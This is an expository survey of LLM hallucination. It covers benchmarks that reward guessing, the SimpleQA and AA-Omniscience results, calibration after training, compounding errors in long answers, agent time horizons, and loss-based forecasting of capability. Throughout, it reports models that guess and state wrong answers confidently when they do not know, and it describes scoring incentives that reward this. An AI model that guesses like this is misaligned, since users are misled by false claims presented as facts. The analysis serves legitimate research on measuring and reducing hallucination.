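In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks to see whether they reward guessing. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, gives a model the same score for admitting uncertainty as for submitting a faulty fix.

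The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. So even the one benchmark that gives some credit for admitting ignorance may give more for making something up.

Developers use such scores to choose their data, training methods and final models. If a new technique makes a model abstain when it is unsure, the model's accuracy usually falls a little, so the technique looks like a change for the worse.

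### One model under two instructions

The best evidence for the guessing view comes from two small OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues asked the questions first as written, then with a note that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
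| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the note, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. With it, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, but the note raised its errors from 21% of questions to 77%. GPT-5-mini's parameters were the same in both runs, so its stored knowledge and its loss on any given text were the same too.

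The guesses GPT-5-mini had withheld were mostly wrong. Answering another 62% of the questions raised its accuracy by 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9 points. Assuming its other answers stayed about the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the note. It had been abstaining on roughly the right questions, but at 43% it was still answering too often for anyone who minds an error as much as they value a correct answer.

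### Four models with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues then tested four larger models on the same 4,326 questions, with and without a check for hallucination. In the check, the model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it says it doesn't know.

The table shows results with no scoring rule in the prompt, then the average score when the prompt stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1. Each share of wrong answers is the difference between two published scores.

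| Model | Right / wrong | Right / wrong with check | Score, stated penalty of 1 | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check cut errors by about two-thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score. This happened even with no penalty for errors, because the model then used the second answer to pick the better of the two instead of abstaining.

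Stating the rule also improved scores without the check. GPT-5 scored 0.18 and Grok 4 scored 0.22 when the penalty of 1 was announced, but they would have scored 0.05 and 0.02 with the same penalty unannounced.

At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models had negative scores without the check, so each would have scored higher by answering nothing. The models were told in the prompt to answer only if they were more than 75% or 90% likely to be right, but their answers were less accurate than that. They nearly always abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores at these two penalties.

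### Knowledge and guessing on AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured knowledge and guessing separately in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Their benchmark has 6,000 questions with short, exact answers, covering 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

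A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate covers only the remaining questions:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate differs from the share of a model's answers that are false. A model that got 90% of the questions right and guessed wrongly on the rest would have a hallucination rate of 100%, though only 10% of its answers would be false. The benchmark's main score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

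At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. The much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, compared with 49% for GPT-5.

Among models with public weights, accuracy rose clearly with size, as the work on storage capacity would predict, but the hallucination rate did not fall consistently. Later results show this more starkly. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post that quotes the leaderboard from June, gives hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 28% for GLM-5.2, which has less than half as many. Yet DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to the estimated floor on new web text. In September, MiniCPM5-1B,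 a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%.

A tiny model can avoid guessing because it has few uncertain cases to judge. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A model that has learned no Māori can simply decline to answer, while one that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

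The benchmark has weaknesses. GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions, and the filtering kept them hard for leading models, so the rates don't carry over to everyday questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model refusing every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

### The latest rates

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the benchmark, which removed saturated questions and corrected faulty ones. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.1 are calculated from their main scores. The last column shows what each model would score if the penalty for an error were 9 points instead of 1.

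| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 48 | −91 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22% | 46 | −130 |

Fable is the best of the four if errors carry no penalty, and by far the worst if each error loses nine points. The last column is a little unfair, since nobody told the models about a penalty that large, and they might have abstained more if told.

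The newest figures are from November 17, in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59%, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55%. Astra ranks second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so it probably gets more than 65% of the questions right. The previous Astra model, GPT-6, had a hallucination rate of 50% on the same version of the benchmark. The new model seems to have more knowledge, and it guesses more often when it lacks the answer.

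Rates from the two versions of the benchmark are not comparable. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15% on the old questions and 4% on the new ones, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed.

The old version allows a rough comparison of the two ways to reduce errors. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%, so it answered about 19% of all questions wrongly. With the same accuracy but Argon's hallucination rate of 15%, it would have got under 6% wrong. To reach that error rate only by learning more facts, with its hallucination rate still at 51%, it would have needed an accuracy of 89%.

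### Why further training breaks calibration

Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, but later training usually has a different goal. Suppose a model gives 60% probability to one date for a battle and 40% to another, and these are the right odds. It will be right 52% of the time if it picks dates at those odds (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and 60% of the time if it always gives the more likely date. Training that rewards only right answers therefore pushes the probability of the more likely date towards 100%, and the model's probabilities no longer show that it was unsure.

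Suppose the training also deducts 3 points for an error. The threshold is then 75%, and the likelier date falls below it, so the best reply is always "I don't know". This also makes the model poorly calibrated, because people writing about the battle would normally give a date. But it removes the false statements, while the first kind of training leaves the model wrong 40% of the time. Both kinds of training produce poor calibration, so poor calibration alone is not evidence that a model has become more truthful.

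To apply the threshold, a model still needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right. Training for accuracy alone could also damage that estimate. A model that always gave the likelier date would give it both times, so the two-answer check would not flag a problem. The check did work on four models that had undergone extensive later training, so in practice some of the signal survives.

### What abstaining costs

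Models that abstain more also withhold some correct answers. In the four-model experiment, the check lowered accuracy by between 3 and 13 percentage points. GPT-5-mini lost about one correct answer for every ten errors avoided, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost about one for every three. Someone who can easily verify an answer, such as a programmer who will run the code anyway, may prefer a model that guesses.

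So the best hallucination rate for most users is probably not zero. Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that the same model can guess in one setting and abstain in another. They admit that this is unlike ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be. Their proposal also leaves out the option of giving a guess and labelling it as one.

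### Why models still guess

Some school exams have long penalised wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues trace the classic analysis of the practice to a 1970 paper. The SimpleQA paper proposed a penalty in 2024, but companies often report accuracy on the benchmark without it. If scoring were the whole problem, one might expect developers to have fixed it by now, at least in their own training.

OpenAI is an awkward case for the theory. Three of the *Nature* paper's four authors work or have worked there, and the company's published guidelines rank a wrong answer below no answer. Yet its newest large model guesses on most of the questions it can't answer, even when the prompt includes an explicit preference for admitting ignorance. The company may still give accuracy scores too much weight, users may prefer confident answers, or training a model to abstain at the right moments may be harder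 than the theory suggests. The four-model experiment shows that accuracy scores would count against a useful technique, but it provides no evidence about why any company did or didn't adopt one.

Companies care about headline scores. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a disclaimer in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model's scores "are the maximum at any effort".

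The incentives have begun to change. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 10% of its main intelligence index on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% on not hallucinating. If the 5% component is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model with Claude Opus 5.5's results would gain from one more guess only if that guess were more than about 80% likely to be right. A newer Artificial Analysis index includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks in the *Nature* review, with an added option to decline. If hallucination rates stay high on tests that penalise guessing, scoring will look like a weaker explanation for hallucination.

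### How well models know what they don't know

The guessing view holds only if models have usable information about their own ignorance, and they have a fair amount. The answers GPT-5-mini withheld were far worse than the ones it gave. About 96% of the answers Gemini 4 Argon gave on version 1.1 were right, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 5.5. Ahdritz and colleagues also trained probes on internal activations and found information about uncertainty that the output probabilities didn't show.

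Kalai and colleagues add that a model needs much less computation to estimate its chance of being right than to find the answer. Reliable estimates therefore seem achievable, though this doesn't show that current training produces them.

Models also fail to use some of the information they have. With a stated penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 on its own and 0.30 when it compared two of its answers. The comparison used only the model's own output, so the extra information was already in the model.

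If GPT-5 had answered every question it could get right and declined the rest, it would have scored about 0.5. A real model is unlikely to reach that score, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. But the gap between 0.30 and 0.5 suggests that a good part of the remaining error comes from the model's poor ability to tell which of its answers are right. Stricter scoring can't remove that part unless training also improves this ability.

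Claude Opus 4.5 still answered 20% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly after comparing two attempts. Two matching answers are only weak evidence of confidence, since a model can make the same poor guess twice. More attempts might have exposed some of these errors, but correcting errors that a model repeats every time would require a source to check against or better training data.

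## Whether small errors accumulate in long answers

Each question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience tests one fact. A biography or a program can run to thousands of tokens, and each token could introduce an error. According to a well-known argument, any error rate per token, however small, therefore ruins long outputs.

### The formula (1 − e)^n

The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, supposed that each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

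P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.001, an answer of 100 tokens is right 90% of the time and one of 1,000 tokens about 37% of the time. At 10,000 tokens, the chance of a right answer is about 1 in 22,000. In his slides, LeCun calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still making this argument in September 2025.

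"The algebra is fine," writes Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. What matters is whether real systems meet the assumptions.

Even if small errors accumulate, the formula sets no maximum length for a correct answer. Half of all answers are right at a length of about 0.69/e tokens, which is 690 tokens if e is one in a thousand and 690,000 if it is one in a million. The conclusion that language models are doomed also requires a reason why e can't keep falling. The entropy of text doesn't provide one, because it sets a minimum for the loss, not for e.

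### Testing the assumptions

Most tokens can't be factually wrong, because they affect only the grammar or the wording. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) formally states the argument that small errors accumulate, but for a task with a single correct response, a condition that fits arithmetic much better than essays. The paper also limits the argument to one kind of failure, in which a model makes a mistake while carrying out a plan.

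Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose one error rate for k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical steps, and a much lower one for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

By one measurement, only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. But concentrating the errors on fewer tokens doesn't by itself make an answer more likely to be free of errors. If answers of 1,000 tokens contain one error on average, and all the errors fall on 90 key tokens, each key token has an error rate of 1.1%. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 90 are right is about 37%, the same as if the errors were spread evenly over all 1,000 tokens.

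The outlook for long answers improves only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that this number may level off, so that reliability stops falling once a model has made the main decisions. That could be true of a program built around a few design choices, but a biography twice as long probably states about twice as many facts. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates on the same benchmark.

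*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Suppose 0.1% of a model's tokens are wrong. If the errors are independent, 37% of 1,000-token answers contain none. If they come in runs of ten, there is on average one run for every ten answers, so about 90% of answers contain no errors. Clustering therefore leaves more answers without errors but puts more errors in the rest.

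The formula holds if each token has the same chance e of making a so-far correct answer wrong, and a wrong answer stays wrong. The errors don't also have to be independent.

The second condition often fails. A commenter on the blog post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning step by step can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. Suppose that at each token, a correct line of reasoning has a 0.1% chance of going wrong and a wrong one has a 5% chance of being corrected. The share of lines of reasoning that are wrong then settles at about 2%, however long they continue.

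*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the context, and that telling them to check their work doesn't fully fix the problem. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped a good deal, but that works only if later steps don't depend on much earlier ones.

### Why a model's own text becomes more random

In pretraining, a model always continues text that somebody else wrote, but when it generates an answer, it continues its own. If it picks an odd word, that word becomes part of the context, which no longer resembles the training text. The model then spreads its probability over more tokens and becomes more likely to pick another odd word.

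*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measures this drift. A model is entropy calibrated if its average entropy on text it generates equals its loss on human text. This is a harder test than the token-level calibration described earlier, which covers only predictions about human text. In theory, if a model's divergence from the true distribution is ε, the gap between entropy and loss at step t can be as large as ε + √(εt). With ε at 0.01 nats, the worst-case gap is about 1 nat after 100 tokens and 2 nats after 400.

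Researchers gave 19 pretrained models the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems, and had them write continuations of up to 1,024 tokens. The models' loss on the human continuations stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, but their entropy on their own continuations kept rising.

Larger models were barely better on ordinary text. The gap shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger had a gap only 11% smaller. On code the exponent was about −0.3, so a model ten times larger had about half the gap. The newer model families did somewhat better, with exponents of about −0.13 on text and −0.35 on code. Cao and colleagues calculate that with an exponent of −0.10, reducing the gap tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data.

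They explain the difference with a toy model that derails whenever it produces a token it saw exactly once in training. After m training tokens, the chance of derailing falls as m^(1/α−1), where α is the exponent in Zipf's law. This chance is the singleton rate again, and it falls as fast as the chance of a new topic in Dębowski's toy language. For the Wikipedia articles and stories, α was close to 1, so the toy model predicts almost no improvement. For code, α was 1.5, so the predicted exponent is −0.33. The match is encouraging, but it is based on only three datasets.

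Developers usually deal with the drift by removing unlikely tokens or reducing their probabilities. One way is to lower the temperature, which exaggerates the differences between probabilities. Suppose the right probabilities for two words are 90% and 10%, and the model has learned them exactly. At a temperature of 0.8, they become 94% and 6%. The entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.23 nats, but the loss on human text rises from 0.325 to 0.337 because people still use the rarer word 10% of the time. Removing the rarer word would make the loss infinite.

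Cao and colleagues found this trade-off in real models too. Lowering the temperature reduced entropy but raised the loss, and so did instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests. Less varied output is a drawback when users want several different attempts at a hard problem, or when developers want artificial training text. Cao and colleagues prove that the trade-off can in principle be avoided by adjusting each candidate token's probability according to how random the text after it would be. Their procedure isn't practical, because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

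These results show that drift is real and that scale alone removes it slowly. They are weak evidence about hallucination, since Cao and colleagues measured randomness and did not check facts. Randomness and factual error can occur separately, as in a rambling story with no falsehoods or a confident biography with many.

### False claims later in an answer

Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that larger models begin their answers more truthfully but become less truthful faster as they go on. Eleven models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, answered prompts from three benchmarks: FActScore, which asks for biographies; LongFact++, which covers a wide range of topics; and WildHallucinations, which covers subjects from real conversations with chatbots. Claude divided each answer into claims and judged whether web sources supported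 them.

Chakrabarti then estimated each model's knowledge gap, which is the share of claims at the start of an answer that are unsupported, and its degradation, which is the relative increase in that share by the end. The table gives the Qwen3 results on FActScore. The unsupported share at the end follows from the first two columns, and the slope is the change in the log-odds of an unsupported claim over the whole answer.

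| Parameters | Unsupported at start | Relative increase | Unsupported at end | Log-odds slope | Supported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 97.0% | 1.6% | 99% | 0.72 | 8.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95% | 0.82 | 13.4% |
| 4 billion | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92% | 1.78 | 28.1% |
| 8 billion | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69% | 1.12 | 47.5% |
| 14 billion | 15.8% | 127.2% | 36% | 1.09 | 67.2% |
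| 32 billion | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45% | 1.65 | 65.1% |

The headline claim is that larger scale shrinks the knowledge gap up to sevenfold, from 97.0% to 13.8%, while degradation grows up to 39-fold, from 5.8% to 229.6%. The 39-fold figure excludes the smallest model because its increase was not statistically significant.

The 39-fold figure comes mostly from the arithmetic of ratios. A model that starts with 90.1% of its claims unsupported can get at most 11% worse before reaching 100%, while one that starts at 13.8% can get about seven times as bad. Log-odds have no such ceiling, and on FActScore their slope shows no clear trend with model size. On LongFact++ the slope does tend to rise with size, but only about threefold, from 0.40 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.14 for the largest, so larger models may really get worse somewhat faster on that benchmark, though by far less than 39-fold.

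The decline within an answer is better established. The slope was statistically significant in 20 of 22 pairings of a model with FActScore or LongFact++. But part of the decline may come from the order in which people and models present facts. A biography usually starts with what somebody is famous for and covers obscure details later. Chakrabarti's analysis accounts for some answers being harder than others, but not for claims getting harder later in the same answer.

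A comparison of neighbouring claims comes closer to showing that errors lead to further errors. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, Qwen3-1.7B made an unsupported claim 48% of the time after a supported one and 68% of the time after an unsupported one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 29% and 50%. Chakrabarti emphasises that the ratio between the two rates was higher for the larger model (1.71, compared with 1.40), but the difference was about 20 percentage points for both models. Obscure facts also tend to appear together, which would produce some of this pattern even if no error caused another.

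The best evidence for a causal effect is an experiment on six of the models. A larger model from the same family calculated its own next-token probabilities alongside each one. Where the larger model gave a high probability to a token that the smaller one underrated, Chakrabarti adjusted the smaller model's probabilities for a couple of tokens. The adjustment kept the average disagreement between the two models the same but reduced how much it varied across candidate tokens. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74%, with the largest reduction for Llama 3.2 3B, from 45.7% to 11.9%.

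So a small change partway through an answer can prevent many later errors, which suggests that some of them don't come from missing knowledge. But Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and four of the six tests used only about 20 answers. The method also requires a better model, and some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge despite the fixed average. Chakrabarti describes the reductions as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve and doesn't present it as ready for use.

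Later errors may also be harder to detect, because models seem to show less uncertainty about a false claim when they have just made another. For the four smallest Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was about 30% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run.

These data don't support the title *Reliability Scales Inversely*. Larger models usually had a higher share of supported claims, and on FActScore, Qwen3-32B was more accurate at the end of its answers than Qwen3-4B was at the start. The main exception is that Qwen3-14B did slightly better overall than Qwen3-32B on two of the three benchmarks. A fair summary is that larger models make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors come late in an answer or follow other errors.

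### What long agent tasks show about independence

If errors were independent and permanent, the long tasks that AI agents now complete would be nearly impossible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons on software tasks of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% range for the second estimate is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR has few very long tasks.

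METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Suppose a task of that length takes an agent a million tokens of reasoning, code and commands. If e were 0.001 and the agent never recovered from an error, its chance of success would be about 1 in 10^435. To succeed half the time without recovery, it would need an e below one in a million. It is much more likely that agents make many mistakes and fix them, since a programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. Majumdar's theory of reliability ceilings supports this explanation. It includes a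 proof that accumulated error is lower when a perfect verifier checks and corrects the text at intervals.

METR's figures also allow a test of whether failures come at a constant rate. If they did, a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 0.32 times as long as those on which it succeeds half the time, because 0.5^0.32 is 0.8. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes the figures for two OpenAI models:

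| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if failures come at a constant rate | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

Both models failed on short tasks more often than a constant rate would predict from their results on longer ones. A constant rate would also keep the ratio between the two horizons fixed, but commenters on *METR time horizons now 10x year* noted in February 2026 that the horizons had begun to diverge.

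The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Some contain a step that a model can't do at all, while others have only steps that are easy for it. So failures are not independent across the steps of a task, because a model that has got through the first hour is probably working on an easier task. No single e can therefore apply to all tasks, though failures could still be roughly independent within a particular one.

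Success on long tasks doesn't carry over to every kind of work. Faisal reports that the same models still fall short of people when a task calls for judgement and has no checkable answer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee. A model writing a biography from memory has the same disadvantage as in these tasks, even if the biography is only a page long, because it gets no failed test or error message when a date is wrong.

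## Whether loss forecasts capability

The length of tasks that AI agents can finish has grown quickly, and developers would like to predict such gains before they pay for a training run. Loss is the natural measure to extrapolate because it falls smoothly with scale. If loss determined ability, the irreducible loss would also determine the limit of ability.

### Telling a model from a human author

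In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, a way to forecast human-like work from reducible loss. Both later helped correct the Chinchilla constants it relied on.

Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. Each token changes the odds by the ratio between the probability that a person would write it and the probability that the model would. If a person did write the text, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token, which is the reducible loss. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, and the logarithm of 9 is 2.2. An ideal judge therefore needs about

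tokens = 2.2/(L − E)

People don't know the exact probabilities, so they need more text than an ideal judge does. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* multiplies the ideal judge's count by a "slowdown factor" with a median of 53. That number came from an internal poll, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective in the model. The text has to fool an expert for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, a range based on the length of a scientific paper. The idea is that a language model whose papers pass for real ones could do scientific work.

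The estimated floor affects how close to human a given model seems. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.95 nats per token. With Hoffmann's floor of 1.69, its reducible loss is 0.26, and a human judge needs about 450 tokens to identify it as a model. With the corrected floor of 1.82, its reducible loss is 0.13, and the judge needs about 900 tokens.

The floor also affects the forecast of compute, though less visibly. Epoch AI's calculation uses only the size and data terms of Hoffmann's formula, so E, the floor, cancels out. But those terms come from the same fit as E, so a different floor changes them. To fool a judge for 21,000 tokens, roughly the middle of Epoch AI's range on a logarithmic scale, a model must lower its reducible loss to about 0.0055 nats. With Hoffmann's constants, the most efficient training run that reaches that loss takes about 3 × 10^34 operations. With the corrected constants,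 which combine a higher floor with a data term that shrinks faster, it takes about 8 × 10^31, less than 1/300 as many.

*A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a forum post about the same kind of reasoning, gives a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 operations, and both results fall within that range. Epoch AI's page lists the constant A as 306, while Hoffmann's value is 406. Using 306 lowers the answer by a factor of about 2.3, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

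Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, because somebody may find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text. It therefore moves every estimate towards 10^25 operations, the scale of the largest training run at the time, so that 10^32 becomes 10^30. But the formula could also be too optimistic, because it uses the loss on human text, while the judge reads text that the model generated. Cao and colleagues found that generated text becomes more random as it goes on, so a judge might recognize a long text as the model's sooner than the formula predicts.

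To estimate a date, Epoch AI combined these requirements with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. The final version of its model gives a median of 2029 for AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, with a 10% chance that it arrives by 2025 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2084 or never. An earlier version gave 2036. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* ran that earlier version with inputs from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and got 2065. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI had assumed 34% to 91%. The date therefore depends at least as much on economics as on the loss curve.

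Epoch AI raised its growth estimates in October 2023 and switched off the page's interactive controls in March 2024. The median year is still ahead, so the forecast can't yet be judged right or wrong. The unadjusted compute bound looks too high to be a practical guide. At the 2023 prices on Epoch AI's page, 10^32 operations would cost about $250 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output. The forecast relies on better algorithms and cheaper hardware to eliminate most of that cost.

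### Delphi and its registered forecast

Forecasts of loss itself have been much more accurate. In 2026 Marin, an open research project, released Delphi, a series of models built to a single recipe that sets the model's size, training data and settings for any compute budget. Before training the largest model, which had 25 billion parameters and trained on about 600 billion tokens, the team registered a forecast of its final loss based on runs with about 300 times less compute. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

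Forecast accuracy depended heavily on the method. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several forecasts for Delphi's seven held-out runs. The team's own forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average, while Hoffmann's formula, fitted to the 81 smaller runs, was off by 0.149. On a different collection of runs, *Skaling* (2026) predicted the loss of the most expensive ones with an average error of 0.6%, about a quarter of the error from Hoffmann's formula.

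Marin has since registered a second forecast, for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 and that the finished model's loss was lower. A better result than predicted is still a forecasting error, but outsiders can see it because the team registered the number in advance.

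Delphi's success is compatible with Mlodozeniec and Frei's finding that equally good fits to the same smaller runs give widely different predictions at 300 times the compute. Their formula had to separate the effects of model size and data, while Marin's recipe sets both for each compute budget and leaves only compute to extrapolate.

Even when compute is the only variable, a forecast can be right when its loss floor is wrong. The table compares two invented curves, 1.8 + 1.4/x^0.1215 and 1.7 + 1.493/x^0.1077, where x is compute divided by 3 × 10^18 operations, Delphi's smallest budget.

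| Training compute (operations) | Loss with a floor of 1.8 | Loss with a floor of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 3.200 | 3.193 |
| 3 × 10^20 | 2.600 | 2.609 |
| 10^23 | 2.195 | 2.186 |
| 10^29 | 1.874 | 1.810 |

The curves stay within 0.01 nats of each other up to 10^23 operations, the size of Delphi's largest run, so using the wrong one would still predict that run's loss to within about 0.4%. The loss there is 0.4 to 0.5 nats above either floor, which leaves enough room for the steeper curve to offset its higher floor. Delphi is therefore good evidence that loss keeps falling smoothly over a 300-fold range, but weak evidence about where it stops falling.

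### From loss to benchmark scores

Marin's team also forecast benchmark scores, in two steps. They first extrapolated a measure that improves steadily even in weak models, such as the loss in bits per byte on a worked solution. They then converted it into accuracy using an S-shaped curve they had fitted to other developers' models. They couldn't extrapolate accuracy directly because, below about 10^21 operations, Delphi's scores stay near chance while the underlying probabilities improve.

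The second step is fragile. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, of which Delphi's largest model solves 25.9%. Using only smaller Delphi models for both steps produced a forecast close to zero, because those models gave almost no correct answers to fit the curve to. Adding eleven stronger non-Delphi models produced a good curve, but Delphi's largest model is near its steepest part, where a small error in predicted loss becomes a large error in predicted accuracy.

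Suppose accuracy is 27% at a loss of 0.52 bits per byte, 38% at 0.51 and 50% at 0.50. Overestimating the loss by 2% lowers the predicted accuracy by more than 10 points. An error of 0.2% would lower it by only about one point, but the forecasts of loss on GSM8K solutions were less accurate than that when they relied on the smallest models. A company training the world's strongest model also has no stronger models from which to learn how accuracy changes with loss.

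Other researchers fit accuracy directly to compute, without using the loss. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe one such study, by Krajewski and colleagues, which uses only models that already score above chance, and cite a 2025 finding by Lourie and colleagues that direct fits are often unreliable. Averages over many benchmarks are easier to predict than results on a single benchmark, because some of the errors cancel out, but a developer worried about one dangerous ability can't rely on an average.

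Van Adrichem and colleagues propose making the benchmark easier until even small models get some answers right. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution. Another lets a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each token the weaker one writes. Accuracy then rises smoothly with the amount of help, and giving more help has much the same effect as using a larger model. The researchers fit one formula relating accuracy to model size and the amount of help, then use it to predict accuracy with no help.

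The stronger-model method predicted the GSM8K score of Delphi's largest model to within 3 percentage points, using models trained with at most 10^20 operations. An ordinary fit to the same models' accuracy predicted a score 13 points too low. Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

The best forecasts on Delphi used several training runs at most budgets. With a single run at each budget, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The method also needs problems with known solutions, which become harder to find as models improve. Still, the comparison suggests that testing a model on an easier version of a task can reveal more about its future ability than measuring its loss does.

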